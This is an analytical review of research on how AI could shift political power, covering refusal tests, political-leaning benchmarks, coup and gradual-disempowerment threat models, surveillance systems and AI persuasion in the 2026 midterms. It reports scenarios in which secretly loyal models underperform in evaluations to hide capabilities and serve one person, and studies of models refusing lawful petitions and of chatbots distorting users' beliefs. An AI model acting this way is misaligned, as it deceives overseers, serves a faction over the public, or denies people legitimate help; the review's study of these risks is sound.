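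Opponents argue that AI is a technology like any other and that its users should decide what it is for. An official who asks for help with "citizen engagement scoring" may be improving public services or building a system to punish dissent, and a model usually lacks the context to tell which. A model that refused everything open to misuse would be useless for most legitimate government work. Democracies already have elections and courts to restrain officials, and an unelected company that trains its model to refuse them is overruling people whom voters chose.

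Both arguments depend on how well those restraints work. A model's refusal adds little protection where courts are independent, and it may obstruct lawful policy. It could add much more where courts are not independent, but a government that controls its courts can probably also choose a more obedient model or pressure the developer. A public test also does not cover the special versions of a model that officials or a developer's own staff may be able to use.

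Evidence from China complicates the case for refusal. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, such as organising a petition. They set the same requests in China, in a foreign democracy or in an invented place by changing only the city names and the word for the government. The four main Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China and 24.0% of the same requests set abroad. The four American models refused 22.9% and 0.0% respectively. In one case, the Chinese model Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user towards official channels when the cities were Chinese.

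The Chinese models were particularly reluctant to help people organise. They refused 59.7% of requests that involved mobilising others and 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion. The gap was about as wide when the activity supported the government (53.7% compared with 23.6%). This resembles what earlier research found about Chinese censorship, which tolerates much criticism but suppresses collective action. The models were able to distinguish criticism from mobilisation. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests, the three models that completed the task correctly labelled criticism as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time. The Chinese models still refused 42% of requests to write such criticism.

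This result is strong because only the place names were swapped, though it does not show whether regulation, training data or caution on the developers' part produced the pattern. Liu and colleagues ran a broader comparison, using requests adapted from Hall's set, to test whether Chinese models were especially reluctant about political requests, compared with other harmful ones. They found a difference of 18.4 percentage points, but the result was inconclusive because assigning the country labels to the eight models at random would produce a difference at least that large about 24% of the time. Counting refusals can also miss answers that avoid helping without openly refusing. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, such answers made up 23% of the Chinese models' responses, compared with 2% in English.

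A model that refuses to help organise a lawful petition is protecting the government from its citizens. So a high refusal rate on political requests is not evidence of safety unless we know what the model refused and who benefited from the refusals. Hall proposes making models better at recognising what they are helping to build, and letting democratic, regulatory and contractual rules determine what they do about it. This is sensible for most official work, but it does not settle what should happen when the government making the request also writes the rules.

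### Political leaning

A model can also favour one side in what it says about politics, and tests of political leaning are more common than tests of power-shifting requests. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 role-plays on subjects such as forming a union and free healthcare. Each role-play has four stages, with increasing pressure to take a position. Three model judges then scored the answers for ten values, five associated with the left and five with the right, and a formula combined these scores into a single score from −100 (entirely right-wing) to 100 (entirely left-wing).

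Seven of the models scored between 25 and 39. Grok scored −7.8, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the judges gave a deliberately balanced answer an average of 15.5 when Khetan and Khetan tested them, so a score of 25 is closer to neutral than it looks. Models also took a much firmer position in the role-play than in response to a plain question, scoring 4.5 rather than 3.1 for commitment on a scale from 0 to 5. This helps researchers detect a leaning, but few users press a chatbot in this way.

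For economic policy, *Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) used a conjoint experiment, a method from opinion research. The researcher shows people options that differ in several respects at once, then infers from their choices, rather than from direct questions, how much each difference matters to them. The paper's scenarios cover fiscal stimulus, monetary policy, trade, taxation and regulation. In one, the model is the trade minister of "Country X". Each proposal comes with a forecast of its effects on seven outcomes, including growth, inflation and inequality.

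Most models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave more weight to high growth, low unemployment and low inequality than to low inflation and low public debt. They still strongly preferred low unemployment and low inequality in decisions about monetary policy, where one might expect inflation to matter most. The main experiment described each outcome only as higher or lower, so it did not distinguish a small rise in inflation from a very large one. Chupilkin also ran tests with numbers, in which the models responded sensibly to the size of a change. These preferences could matter if a finance ministry asked a model to rank its options. Whether the preferences are left-wing depends partly on the definition, since politicians of every party promise growth and jobs.

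*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a June 2026 test in which The Washington Post asked six models political questions that researchers had designed. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Even Arya, which the social media platform Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, did so in 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers. The Decoder cautions that sorting answers into left and right may be too simple, because on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or universal human rights.

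In all three tests, most models leaned left when asked about politics. Showing that this influences people would also require evidence that the leaning appears in ordinary use, and that people see it, change their minds because of it, and then act differently. The large effects in the persuasion experiments came from models instructed to persuade, and an answer that merely leans one way may have a much smaller effect. An obvious leaning can even make a model less persuasive, as when people who thought ChatGPT was partisan became harder for it to persuade. The three tests also don't measure whom a model will help. A model that argues against the death penalty when asked for its view might still write as good a speech for a candidate who supports it as for one who opposes it.

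There is some evidence that the first step often fails. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models for authoritarian attitudes, using 15 questionnaires that psychologists had validated on people and 1,000 realistic writing requests, such as one for a policy statement about Saudi Arabia's politics. All the models agreed with a substantial share of the authoritarian statements in the questionnaires, but they expressed such views much less often in the writing tasks. Part of the drop may be because the writing tasks give a model fewer openings to reveal an attitude. Either way, a questionnaire score would have been a poor estimate of what users see.

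Einwiller and colleagues also found that a short authoritarian instruction from the system's operator made 15 of the 17 models more authoritarian. A model's leaning therefore depends partly on its instructions, and a company or government that runs a chatbot can change it without retraining the model. Testing the model without special instructions would not detect such a change.

Voting advice comes closer to influence, because the user has asked what to do. In *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy* (Gilson, 2026), Hall describes a study of the recommendations that AI models gave to voters in Japan. Every model told users with left-of-centre views to vote for the Japanese Communist Party. Hall attributes this to the sources available to the models. The major Japanese news outlets block AI systems from their content, while the Communist Party's newspaper leaves its archives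 open. A questionnaire about the models' values would not have uncovered this cause, and retraining those values might not remove it. Measuring the models' influence would also require knowing how many voters asked for advice and how many followed it.

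## The case that the danger lies in institutions, not in models

The one-sided voting advice in Japan had a cause outside the models, in newspapers' decisions about who could read their archives. Some scholars think the main political hazard of AI also lies outside the models. Suppose two countries buy the same facial-recognition system. In one, the police need a judge's permission to search for a face, while in the other, the interior minister can search for anyone. The system would get the same benchmark score in both countries, although the opposition has much more to fear in the second. Google DeepMind conceded in 2023 that tests of models could miss risks that depend on social and political forces. On the institutional view, those forces account for most of the danger, because power depends on who controls an AI system, where they install it and who can stop them.

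### AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the premise that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, who might refuse to help. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same. In a hypothetical case, a president needs 20 officers to carry out an illegal order, and each has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 12% (0.9²⁰), compared with 81% if he needs only two officers. Real officers watch what the others do, so the true figures would differ, but a plan that needs fewer people has fewer chances to fail.

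Forethought then supposes that AI systems surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and can also control robots. Military and commercial competition would push institutions to adopt them. A leader could then replace many of the people whose refusal would have stopped him, provided the systems serve him. He might openly insist that they do, for example by arguing that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief. Forethought calls the result "singular loyalty". Someone at the developer might instead covertly train the systems to serve one person, and they could pass on this "secret loyalty" when they help to build their successors.

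A small group could also gain an advantage through "exclusive access" to the most capable systems, even without AI in the army. Forethought expects access to narrow because training costs are rising, the first company to automate AI research may pull far ahead, and a government might merge rival projects. Access could narrow inside each company too. Employees already use "helpful-only" models, which have few safety guardrails, months before the public gets a more restricted version. As capabilities become more dangerous, developers will probably restrict access even for their own staff. But a chief executive could demand an exemption on grounds of productivity, or a head of state on grounds of national security. Once AI systems do most of the research, few human researchers will need access either.

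This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on tests of public models. A refusal score like PowerBench's applies to the version the public can use, while an insider may have one that never refuses. Safety testing could even increase insiders' advantage over the public, because a developer that finds a model dangerously good at hacking would naturally restrict it to a few people. Forethought adds that insiders could tell a secretly loyal model to underperform in evaluations, so outsiders might not know how capable it is.

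Forethought describes several routes from there to a coup. The leader could give orders to military systems that already obey him, hack systems that do not, or secretly build a new force. He would not need to control the whole army, because coups have sometimes succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

Forethought says that all of this requires AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. Singular and secret loyalties matter most once governments and armies use AI widely. Exclusive access is the most plausible part of the argument today, since companies already use models internally before they release them. But it is dangerous only if the private systems are much better than everyone else's. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists reasons why they might not be. Automated research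 might fail to produce runaway progress, rivals might catch up, and commercial competition might keep good models available to consumers.

Forethought recommends some tests of models, including audits for secret loyalties that examine the training data and code as well as the model. Most of its other proposals concern institutions. Developers would share their best capabilities with several independent bodies, armies would buy AI from several suppliers, and no single person would direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

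### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without an event as noticeable as a coup. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than voting, although it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. The closest example is a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and can give its citizens less attention.

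AI could gradually reduce institutions' dependence on people. Companies that replace workers with cheaper AI outcompete those that do not, so wages shrink as a share of national income. The state comes to rely on taxes from AI profits. It automates part of its police and army, which removes people who might have refused an order, and it uses AI to draft laws that citizens find harder to understand. Each decision makes sense to whoever makes it, and each AI system may do exactly what its user asked, in which case a test for harmful behaviour would detect none.

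Suppose a country's income is 100 and its workers earn 60 of it, which is close to labour's share in the United States over the past century. If income grows to 500 while the workers' share falls to 15%, they earn 75, a quarter more than before. With a flat tax of 20%, government revenue rises from 20 to 100, but the amount that comes from workers rises only from 12 to 15, so their share of revenue falls from 60% to 15%. Someone who looked only at wages would think things were going well, but the government now has much less to lose from a general strike. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative" disempowerment. In the "absolute" kind, AI systems compete with people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

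One institution cannot easily repair the damage in another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it prevents poverty, but citizens then rely for their income on a state that no longer depends on them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a similar path, in which AI takes over work until people cannot afford to live. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, in how society integrates AI and meets people's needs.

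The argument is weakest where it moves from economic usefulness to political power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues answer that elections could continue but matter less, as politicians rely on AI systems to advise them and to implement the law. That may be right, but they support it mainly with incentives and historical comparisons, and rentier states still employ human soldiers and officials. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls while employers still need people for much of their work, people keep much of their leverage.

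### Systems already in use

Both arguments are about the future, but governments and police forces already use AI in ways that weaken checks on power. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems from countries with different kinds of government. It uses public documents, audits and investigative reporting to follow each system through ten stages, from the idea through purchase, testing and oversight to its current state.

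| System | Where and for what | Enabling feature |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China, policing in Xinjiang | Pools medical, location and communications data, among others |
| Sfera | Russia, paying by face on the Moscow metro | Police can use it to find protesters |
| Lavender | Israel, identifying military targets in Gaza | Loose criteria and hasty human review |
| Flock Safety cameras | United States, reading number plates | Private owners hold data under weak oversight |
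| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom, identifying suspects | Little regulation and wide police discretion |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands, detecting welfare fraud | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |

Moscow introduced Sfera as a convenience for passengers. By 2022, according to reports that Sania and colleagues cite, the police had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. They also arrested some former protesters before public holidays, when no protest had begun. In Xinjiang, the cameras use advanced computer vision, but simple rules determine whom the police detain. Lavender reportedly misidentified about 10% of its targets. The Israeli military said that analysts checked every target against international law, but investigative reporters found that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each, checking only whether the target was male.

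Sania and colleagues conclude that the enabling features are "not necessarily tied to highly accurate or advanced AI systems". Lavender's errors made it more dangerous, and a threshold based on high capability would have missed the detention rules in Xinjiang. They found enabling features in both democracies and autocracies, in varying combinations.

Six cases are too few to show which features matter most. The researchers chose surveillance, policing and similar systems with enough public documentation, and they postponed studying features that might prevent abuse. Without comparable systems that did little harm, nobody can tell how much each feature adds to the danger. The cases do show that a crude system can be enough for repression, but a more capable one might still be worse, since it might let the same police force watch many more people.

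SlimmeCheck is also a case where testing worked. Amsterdam's evaluations showed that the system was biased and performed worse than the city's existing method, so officials abandoned it. The tests mattered because the city had run a pilot, let outsiders help evaluate it, and was willing to act on the results.

### Counting the companies behind the best models

People who hold the institutional view would measure how concentrated AI development is, how many decisions institutions delegate to AI, how much they depend on it, and who can override it. Concentration seems easiest to measure. One proposed index counts the companies that developed the k best models on a public benchmark.

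In July 2026, the top three models on the Remote Labor Index were, in order, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The concentration index is therefore 1 when k is 2, and 2 when k is 3. Similarly, Forethought reports that by April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the ranking on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions.

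A low count is a reasonable warning sign, but the index depends heavily on the choice of k and of the benchmark. A ranking that included only one model from each company would always give an index of k, however concentrated the industry was. The count also doesn't measure how much people use each model. Suppose three companies each have a model in the top three. The index is 3 whether they share the market equally or one has 90% of users and the others have 5% each. Economists account for this by squaring each company's share, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. Equal shares give 1/(3 × (1/3)²) = 3, while the lopsided market gives 1/(0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05²), or about 1.2, which is close to the value of 1 for a monopoly.

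Better market data would still omit the systems that matter most to Forethought's argument. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies that develop them, and some may never be released. The index would stay at 2 if OpenAI or Anthropic had an unreleased model far ahead of the rest, or if each company let only its chief executive use its best model. Counting the people with unrestricted access would be more informative, but Stix and colleagues note that little is publicly known about internal use.

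Having more developers would make it harder for one group to monopolise the best systems, but it would also give someone who wants help with a power grab more models to try, so a higher number of developers isn't always safer.

### Delegation, dependence and override

For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's share of GDP. For politics, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it, and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces. They concede that there is often no external standard for judging these figures. For example, if AI systems made 30% of large companies' decisions, nobody would know whether that was too many.

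Some governments already keep records that could help measure how much officials delegate to chatbots. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* studied three governments that use transparency registers, such as Germany's "Marketplace of AI opportunities" and a Swiss database of AI projects. Measuring delegation would also require data on how often officials accept a chatbot's suggestions, and on what subjects.

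Dependence on a shared supplier is a separate problem. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* warns that when offices in every branch of government use the same few models, a developer could gain a great deal of power by nudging the outputs in one direction. A legislature that uses a ministry's own model to review the ministry's forecast has no independent check. A government could measure its dependence by recording which model each office uses and what work would stop if the supplier withdrew it.

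Whether reviewers use their right to override a system is hard to measure. In the Lavender case, analysts officially had that right but, according to the reporting, seldom took the time to use it properly. If a system is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and its reviewers reject only one recommendation, they have approved at least nine errors. In practice nobody knows the error rate, so a low rejection rate could mean either that the system is excellent or that nobody is checking. Auditors could find out by inserting cases with known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. Written justifications are weaker evidence. Police officers who search Flock Safety's data must record a reason, but investigators found that the reasons were often too vague to audit.

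### Loss of autonomy in real conversations

Companies that run chatbots can study dependence more directly, because they have their users' conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's consumer site Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. The lead researchers work at Anthropic, and two of their co-authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

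They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. In their example, a resident is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting economic growth first when she cares more about conservation, or draft a public comment that misstates her position. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so a driver who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS is not disempowered.

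A transcript rarely reveals what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from none to severe. On the scale for actions, the rating is mild if a person asks whether to send a message now, and severe if they hand over many decisions in different parts of life. More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

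Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million. The rates for value judgments and actions were lower, but both were above one in 10,000. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message the chatbot had written. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

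Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on society and culture, and less than 1% of those on software development. In a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback, the rate appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kind of user who gives feedback may have changed. Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential positively more often than average, so a developer that monitored only customer satisfaction could make the problem worse without noticing.

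This is some of the best evidence on how real use affects autonomy, but it measures something narrower than political power. A citizen can be well informed, act on her own values and still have no influence over her government. Sharma and colleagues describe Kulveit's scenario as more permanent and structural than theirs. They suggest the two are linked, because people who work with AI assistants may outcompete people who work without them, and if the assistants distort their users' judgment, a growing share of the economy's work will depart from what people value. Testing this would require following people and organisations over time, which an analysis of single conversations cannot do.

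### Whether institutional measures come too late

People who test models can reply, with good reason, that institutional measures arrive late, as do the adoption and GDP figures that GDPval is meant to anticipate. Labour's share of US income has stayed near 60% for over a century. By the time it fell sharply, companies might already have reorganised around AI, and displaced workers might have lost much of their bargaining power.

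The institutional literature supports this reply. Kulveit and colleagues say that economic growth could mask the loss of human influence, that the loss could become effectively irreversible, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. 80,000 Hours adds that elections may be too infrequent to keep up with very fast progress, and that powerful people could use AI to confuse the public about what is happening. If so, the people who most need to understand the warning signs may be unable to agree on what those signs mean.

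The reply works better against measures of outcomes, such as wages or tax revenue, than against measures of who is allowed to do what. An inspector can check, before any abuse occurs, whether a chief executive has a model that nobody monitors, an army has only one AI supplier, or a judge can order the police to stop a search. The main obstacle is secrecy. When Forethought wrote its report, no rule required companies to disclose the capabilities of models they used internally. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies share this information with selected government agencies, although that would help little if the government were the threat.

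Such an inspector would still need tests of models, because a list of who has access does not show how serious a lapse is. Unmonitored access is a minor lapse if the model is weak, but it could be the start of a coup if the model can break into military networks.

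## Whether test results predict effects outside the test

A developer whose model out-argues champion debaters, or drafts contracts about as well as lawyers do, would like to know how releasing it to the public will affect votes and jobs. Researchers who test persuasion or paid work directly expect their results to give some warning of these effects. Those who think the danger lies in institutions expect test results and real effects to be loosely connected, because so much besides the model affects the outcome. For most political tasks, nobody has the data to settle the disagreement. Persuasion and paid work are exceptions, because researchers have tested both and people now use AI for both outside the laboratory.

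*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the fullest case that test results for persuasion have not predicted effects outside the test. Tadepalli accepts that AI systems beat expert humans at persuasion in experiments but finds no sign of this in elections or on social media. He thinks this matters beyond politics, because few other skills that lack an answer key let anyone compare test results with real events.

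### The price of a voter's attention

Voters have to receive a message before they can accept or reject it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction, which the political scientist John Zaller made in 1992, to estimate what AI persuasion would cost a campaign. An experiment measures only acceptance because it pays people to pay attention, while a campaign has to buy voters' attention. The cost per persuaded voter is therefore the cost of reaching one person divided by the chance that reaching them changes their mind.

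In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, a conversation with a chatbot raised support for giving illegal immigrants cheaper college tuition by about 13 percentage points, and so did a three-minute video of a teacher. They based their cost estimates on the roughly 5 points that remained after five weeks, and then tried recruiting people to talk to a chatbot. A $199.74 advertisement on Meta's platforms led to 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. If 5 conversations in 100 produce a lasting supporter, each supporter costs $3.68/0.05, or about $74.

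| Method | Cost per person | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta ad inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Meta ad that also offers $1 for chatting | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Paid participants on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube ad that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

The last row represents ordinary campaigning. Its low effect comes from a survey of 12 academics and campaign practitioners, who estimated how much of an advertisement's experimental effect would remain on YouTube, where people are waiting to watch something else. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest, which reduces the effect from 5 points to 0.05, and the higher of two price estimates. They did not discount the chatbots' effect.

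The result of the comparison depends on these choices. With the median expert's 14%, the advertisement costs about $7 per persuaded voter, roughly a seventh of the lowest chatbot estimate. Chatbots probably need a smaller discount than advertisements, since someone who starts a conversation is paying attention. But they need some discount, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the participants in their experiments engaged more readily than the people they recruited through Meta. The figures of $48 to $74 against $100 are therefore not evidence that chatbots are the cheaper way to win votes.

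The paper concludes that chatbots posed little threat at the time, mainly because it was hard to get large numbers of people to talk to them. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for about 5,500 votes if every one of them talked to the chatbot. On Meta, 8,253 people saw an offer of a dollar to talk to the chatbot, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the offer to 130 million adults would yield about 57,000 votes. A month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million people and yield 21,000 votes.

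Those last two estimates are nearly the same per person reached: 4.4 votes per 10,000 people for the chatbot offer and 5 for the video. But the video's figure again depends on the 1% discount. At 14%, the YouTube campaign would yield 294,000 votes, and advertising would be far ahead on scale as well as cost. The conclusion that chatbots posed little extra threat was therefore better supported than the paper's figures suggest, at least for the Claude models tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025. In the 2026 experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, newer models were clearly more persuasive than a campaign video. That lowers the cost of persuading someone who is already talking to a chatbot, but it does not lead more people to start talking to one.

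### Advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first large test of AI in campaigning since those experiments. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that spending to promote such ads was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle. According to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (NHPR, 2026), over 90% of the money supported Republican candidates, many of whom lost. Tadepalli takes this as evidence that the ads did not work.

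The $187 million is an estimate by the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. Its staff count an advertisement if it carries an AI disclaimer, if the press or a tracking firm has reported its use of AI, or if they spot the AI themselves and confirm it. Most of the advertisements had no disclaimer, so the true total is probably higher. But the count also covers very different uses of AI, from realistic fakes of famous politicians to subtle improvements of the picture, as the project's researchers explain in Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026). In Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows*, an interview from the 2024 campaign, the researcher Scott Brennen said that political advertisements in general have little effect on which candidate people choose, though they can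 affect turnout and fundraising.

The persuasion experiments tested a different use of AI, in which a system answered a person's objections for a quarter of an hour, mostly with facts. One of the midterm advertisements shows Democratic politicians in ancient Greek dress plotting inside a Trojan horse. It is still a short video that viewers did not ask for, and AI changes only how the campaign produces it. Measuring what AI added would require comparing the advertisement with the one the campaign would otherwise have made. At Chen and colleagues' figure of $100 per persuaded voter, $187 million of advertising would win about 1.9 million supporters for a policy, whether a film crew or a computer made the pictures.

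Election results are also poor evidence of whether AI-made advertisements work. One such advertisement supporting Ken Paxton in the Republican Senate primary in Texas showed his rival, John Cornyn, dancing with a Democrat, and Paxton won. His campaign and its supporters then made several deepfakes of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, and Paxton lost. Paxton might have won the primary and lost the general election without any AI-made advertisements, so the results don't show that they work in primaries and fail in general elections.

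The Democratic strategist Basil Smikle, however, told NHPR that many of the advertisements were too absurd to persuade, and the Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser found none of them memorable. Their views deserve some weight, but perhaps not much, because a 2024 study cited by Chen and colleagues found that political practitioners are poor at predicting which messages will persuade the public.

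### Text conversations with voters

A few campaigns did use AI to hold conversations, which is much closer to what the experiments measured. Tadepalli writes that one campaign got replies from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted, and that only 10 to 20% of those stayed for an hour or more. Both figures appear in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, but they come from two sources. The 1.7% comes from Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, whose campaign sent 23,000 texts and had about 400 conversations. The 10 to 20% comes from Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, which runs such chatbots for campaigns.

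Santalucia had given different figures in July, in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026): 5 to 10% of people replied, and 10 to 20% of those exchanged ten or more texts. Ten short texts can take a few minutes, or an afternoon if the voter pauses between replies, so the two descriptions may fit the same conversations. Both come from a company that sells the service. The totals that campaigns and vendors report are easier to compare.

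| Sender | Texts or recipients | Replies or conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsi campaign | 23,000 | about 400 | 1.7% |
| Vector Political, by July 2026 | 2.5 million | 20,000 to 30,000 | 0.8 to 1.2% |
| Vector Political, later total | over 3 million | over 35,000 | about 1.2% |
| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin | over 1.1 million | over 10,000 | about 0.9% |

The last row comes from Wisconsin Public Radio, which reported on a chatbot that texted undecided voters in support of Chris Taylor, a candidate for the state's Supreme Court. Vector counts texts, so if it sent each voter several, the share of people who replied was higher than the rate in the table. Even so, about one reply per hundred texts seems typical.

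This low reply rate is weak evidence about the AI. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told KERA News that in almost all cases a person writes and sends the first text, and the AI steps in only when somebody answers. The rate therefore mostly measures how people feel about political texts. Judging the AI by it would require the rate for conversations that human volunteers continue, which is not in any of these reports. Some of the chatbots were also used mainly to find out what voters cared about. The experiments predict only whether people change their minds, and nobody in these reports measured that among the people who replied.

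AI seems better suited to text than to the telephone. DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn’t* reports that an AI system called almost 1,000 voters in 2024 for Matthew Diemer, a Democrat in Ohio. Nearly all hung up within seconds of hearing a voice that introduced itself as an AI volunteer.

### What a million texts would do

This illustrative example combines figures from several sources that covered different groups of people. In it, a campaign texts 1,000,000 voters. If 1.7% reply and 10 to 20% of those stay engaged, the chatbot has a real conversation with 1,700 to 3,400 people. If those people move by 13 points on average, about as much as participants did in the British experiments, the average opinion of all the voters texted moves by 0.02 to 0.04 points (13 × 0.0017 to 13 × 0.0034).

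The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Requiring an hour is too strict, because the median conversation in the British experiments lasted 14 minutes. Assuming a 13-point shift is too generous for an election, since the chatbot in the 2024 American experiment moved Trump voters only 3.9 points towards Harris.

| Who counts as persuadable | Share of those texted | Shift among them | Shift in the overall average |
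|---|---|---|---|
| Repliers who stay engaged | 0.17 to 0.34% | 13 points | 0.02 to 0.04 points |
| The same people, choosing a candidate | 0.17 to 0.34% | 3.9 points | about 0.01 points |
| Everyone who replies | 1.7% | 13 points | 0.22 points |
| Repliers who send ten or more texts, at the July rates | 0.5 to 2% | 13 points | 0.07 to 0.26 points |

The chatbot is very persuasive in every row, but the effect on the whole group is small. If the shift is in the share of people who support the campaign's position, 0.22 points is 2,200 voters in a million. That could decide an extremely close race, though it would not be visible in any poll.

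A controlled comparison would also need a very large sample to detect the smallest effects. With the standard deviation of 20 points used earlier for persuasion experiments, measuring a difference to within 0.04 points would take about 1.9 million people in each of two groups. The absence of a visible effect in a state's results is therefore almost no evidence about how persuasive the chatbot was, and the experiments could still be accurate for the people who talk to it.

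### The missing swing

Tadepalli puts most weight on the overall result. He argues that if AI messages were changing minds, there should have been a late swing towards the Republicans, who sent most of them. The polls would have partly missed that swing, so Republicans should have beaten their polls. But Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) found that polls understated the Democrats' margin by about 4 points on average across 27 races for governor and the Senate.

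A polling error combines everything that could make a poll differ from the result. Pew Research Center thought it much too early to identify the cause, because data on who voted take time to compile. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) attributes most of the error to turnout. Morris argues that pollsters reached a representative set of people but misjudged which of them would vote, especially where they relied most on voting history. If he is right, the error is very weak evidence about whether anyone changed their mind. The average miss was also not especially large, at 3.5 points by Morris's estimate, compared with a typical 2.8 since 1998.

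Timing also weakens the argument. Campaigns had spent $137 million on AI-made advertisements by mid-October, according to figures in NDTV's *AI-Generated Political Ads Flood US Midterms, Raising Deepfake Concerns* (2026). The final polls would have included any change of opinion those advertisements had caused by then, so only persuasion in the last days could have produced the swing Tadepalli looks for.

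The election results are evidence against very large effects. If AI had moved the country eight points towards the Republicans in the final week, something even stronger must have moved it back, and nobody has suggested what. But the results cannot distinguish an effect of half a point from none. Most observers would not have expected a larger effect from human campaigners either. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis of 49 field experiments which found that contact from campaigns has minimal persuasive effects in general elections. An AI system could therefore be more persuasive than a professional canvasser and still barely change the result.

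### Covert influence operations

Foreign governments that run fake accounts have fewer scruples than campaigns, but Tadepalli points out that they have done no better. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. None of the five operations in its first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts, apparently because nobody else was replying.

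This is a good argument that fluent text alone does not attract an audience. But that first report describes operations using models from 2024 or earlier, before AI had overtaken skilled humans in experiments. It also covers only operations that OpenAI detected. A more careful operator might avoid detection or run an open model on its own computers, where OpenAI would have no logs. The failures show that using AI does not guarantee success, but we can't tell from them how often undetected operations succeed.

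Tadepalli also mentions that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing against limits on chip exports. He doubts that an unknown account posting a slogan ever changed anybody's mind. He may be right, but he offers no measurement.

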